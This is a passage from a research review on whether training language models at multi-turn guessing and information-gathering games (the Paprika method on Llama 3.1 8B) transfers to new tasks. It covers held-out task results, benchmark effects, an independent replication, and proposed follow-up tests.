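Training studies offer a stronger test, because they can show whether practice at one task improves performance at another. Tajwar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten groups of tasks that require gathering information over several turns, including Twenty Questions, Guess My City, Battleship, Wordle, the murder mystery and customer service. Their method, Paprika, has the model play each task many times, then trains it to prefer its quick wins to its slower or failed attempts. Training on about 22,500 examples raised the average success rate across the ten groups by 47% of its original value.

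To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left one group of tasks out of the training and tested the model on it. The clearest result came from a task in which the model tries several options with unknown average rewards and then names the best one. After training only on the other nine groups, the model's success rate on this task rose from 42% to 62%. It also rose on the other groups for which the researchers show results, but only minimally on Mastermind, where the player guesses a secret code. They warn that performance on some tasks might not improve or might even get worse.

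This is good evidence that practice at gathering information can carry over to a new task. It is weaker evidence that practice at guessing games in particular carries over, because the training mixed them with many other tasks. Training only on guessing games and testing on customer service would be much closer to what Hutson and colleagues have in mind. The 20-point improvement also comes from many attempts by the model at a single test problem.

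Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed after the training. The model went from 46.7 to 46.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 24.6 to 25.3 on a set of hard mathematics problems. These tests were meant to check that the training did no harm. It did none, but it also didn't make the model noticeably better at answering questions.

An independent test was less encouraging. The specially trained Llama that Pedrozo and colleagues used in their city game was the Paprika model, which had trained on guessing cities. Yet with the list hidden, it did no better than the ordinary version, winning 78% of its games while the ordinary version won 81%. With the list shown, both versions won every game and took about nine and a half turns. Each version played only 120 games per condition, so the results don't exclude an improvement of several points. But they suggest that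 a skill learned under one set of rules, with one oracle, can shrink or disappear when these change, even if the game is nominally the same.

Researchers would need to test many models on both the guessing game and a practical task, such as clarifying vague requests, to find out whether game scores predict anything useful. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a correlation between the two scores would not be enough. The game would also have to predict success at the practical task better than an ordinary test of knowledge and reasoning does.

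A simpler test would compare one model with and without an instruction. In GuessingGame, telling Llama to ask open-ended questions raised its success rate by 58 points. Researchers could give Llama a set of vague user requests, with and without that instruction, and check whether the instruction makes its finished work match what the users wanted more often.
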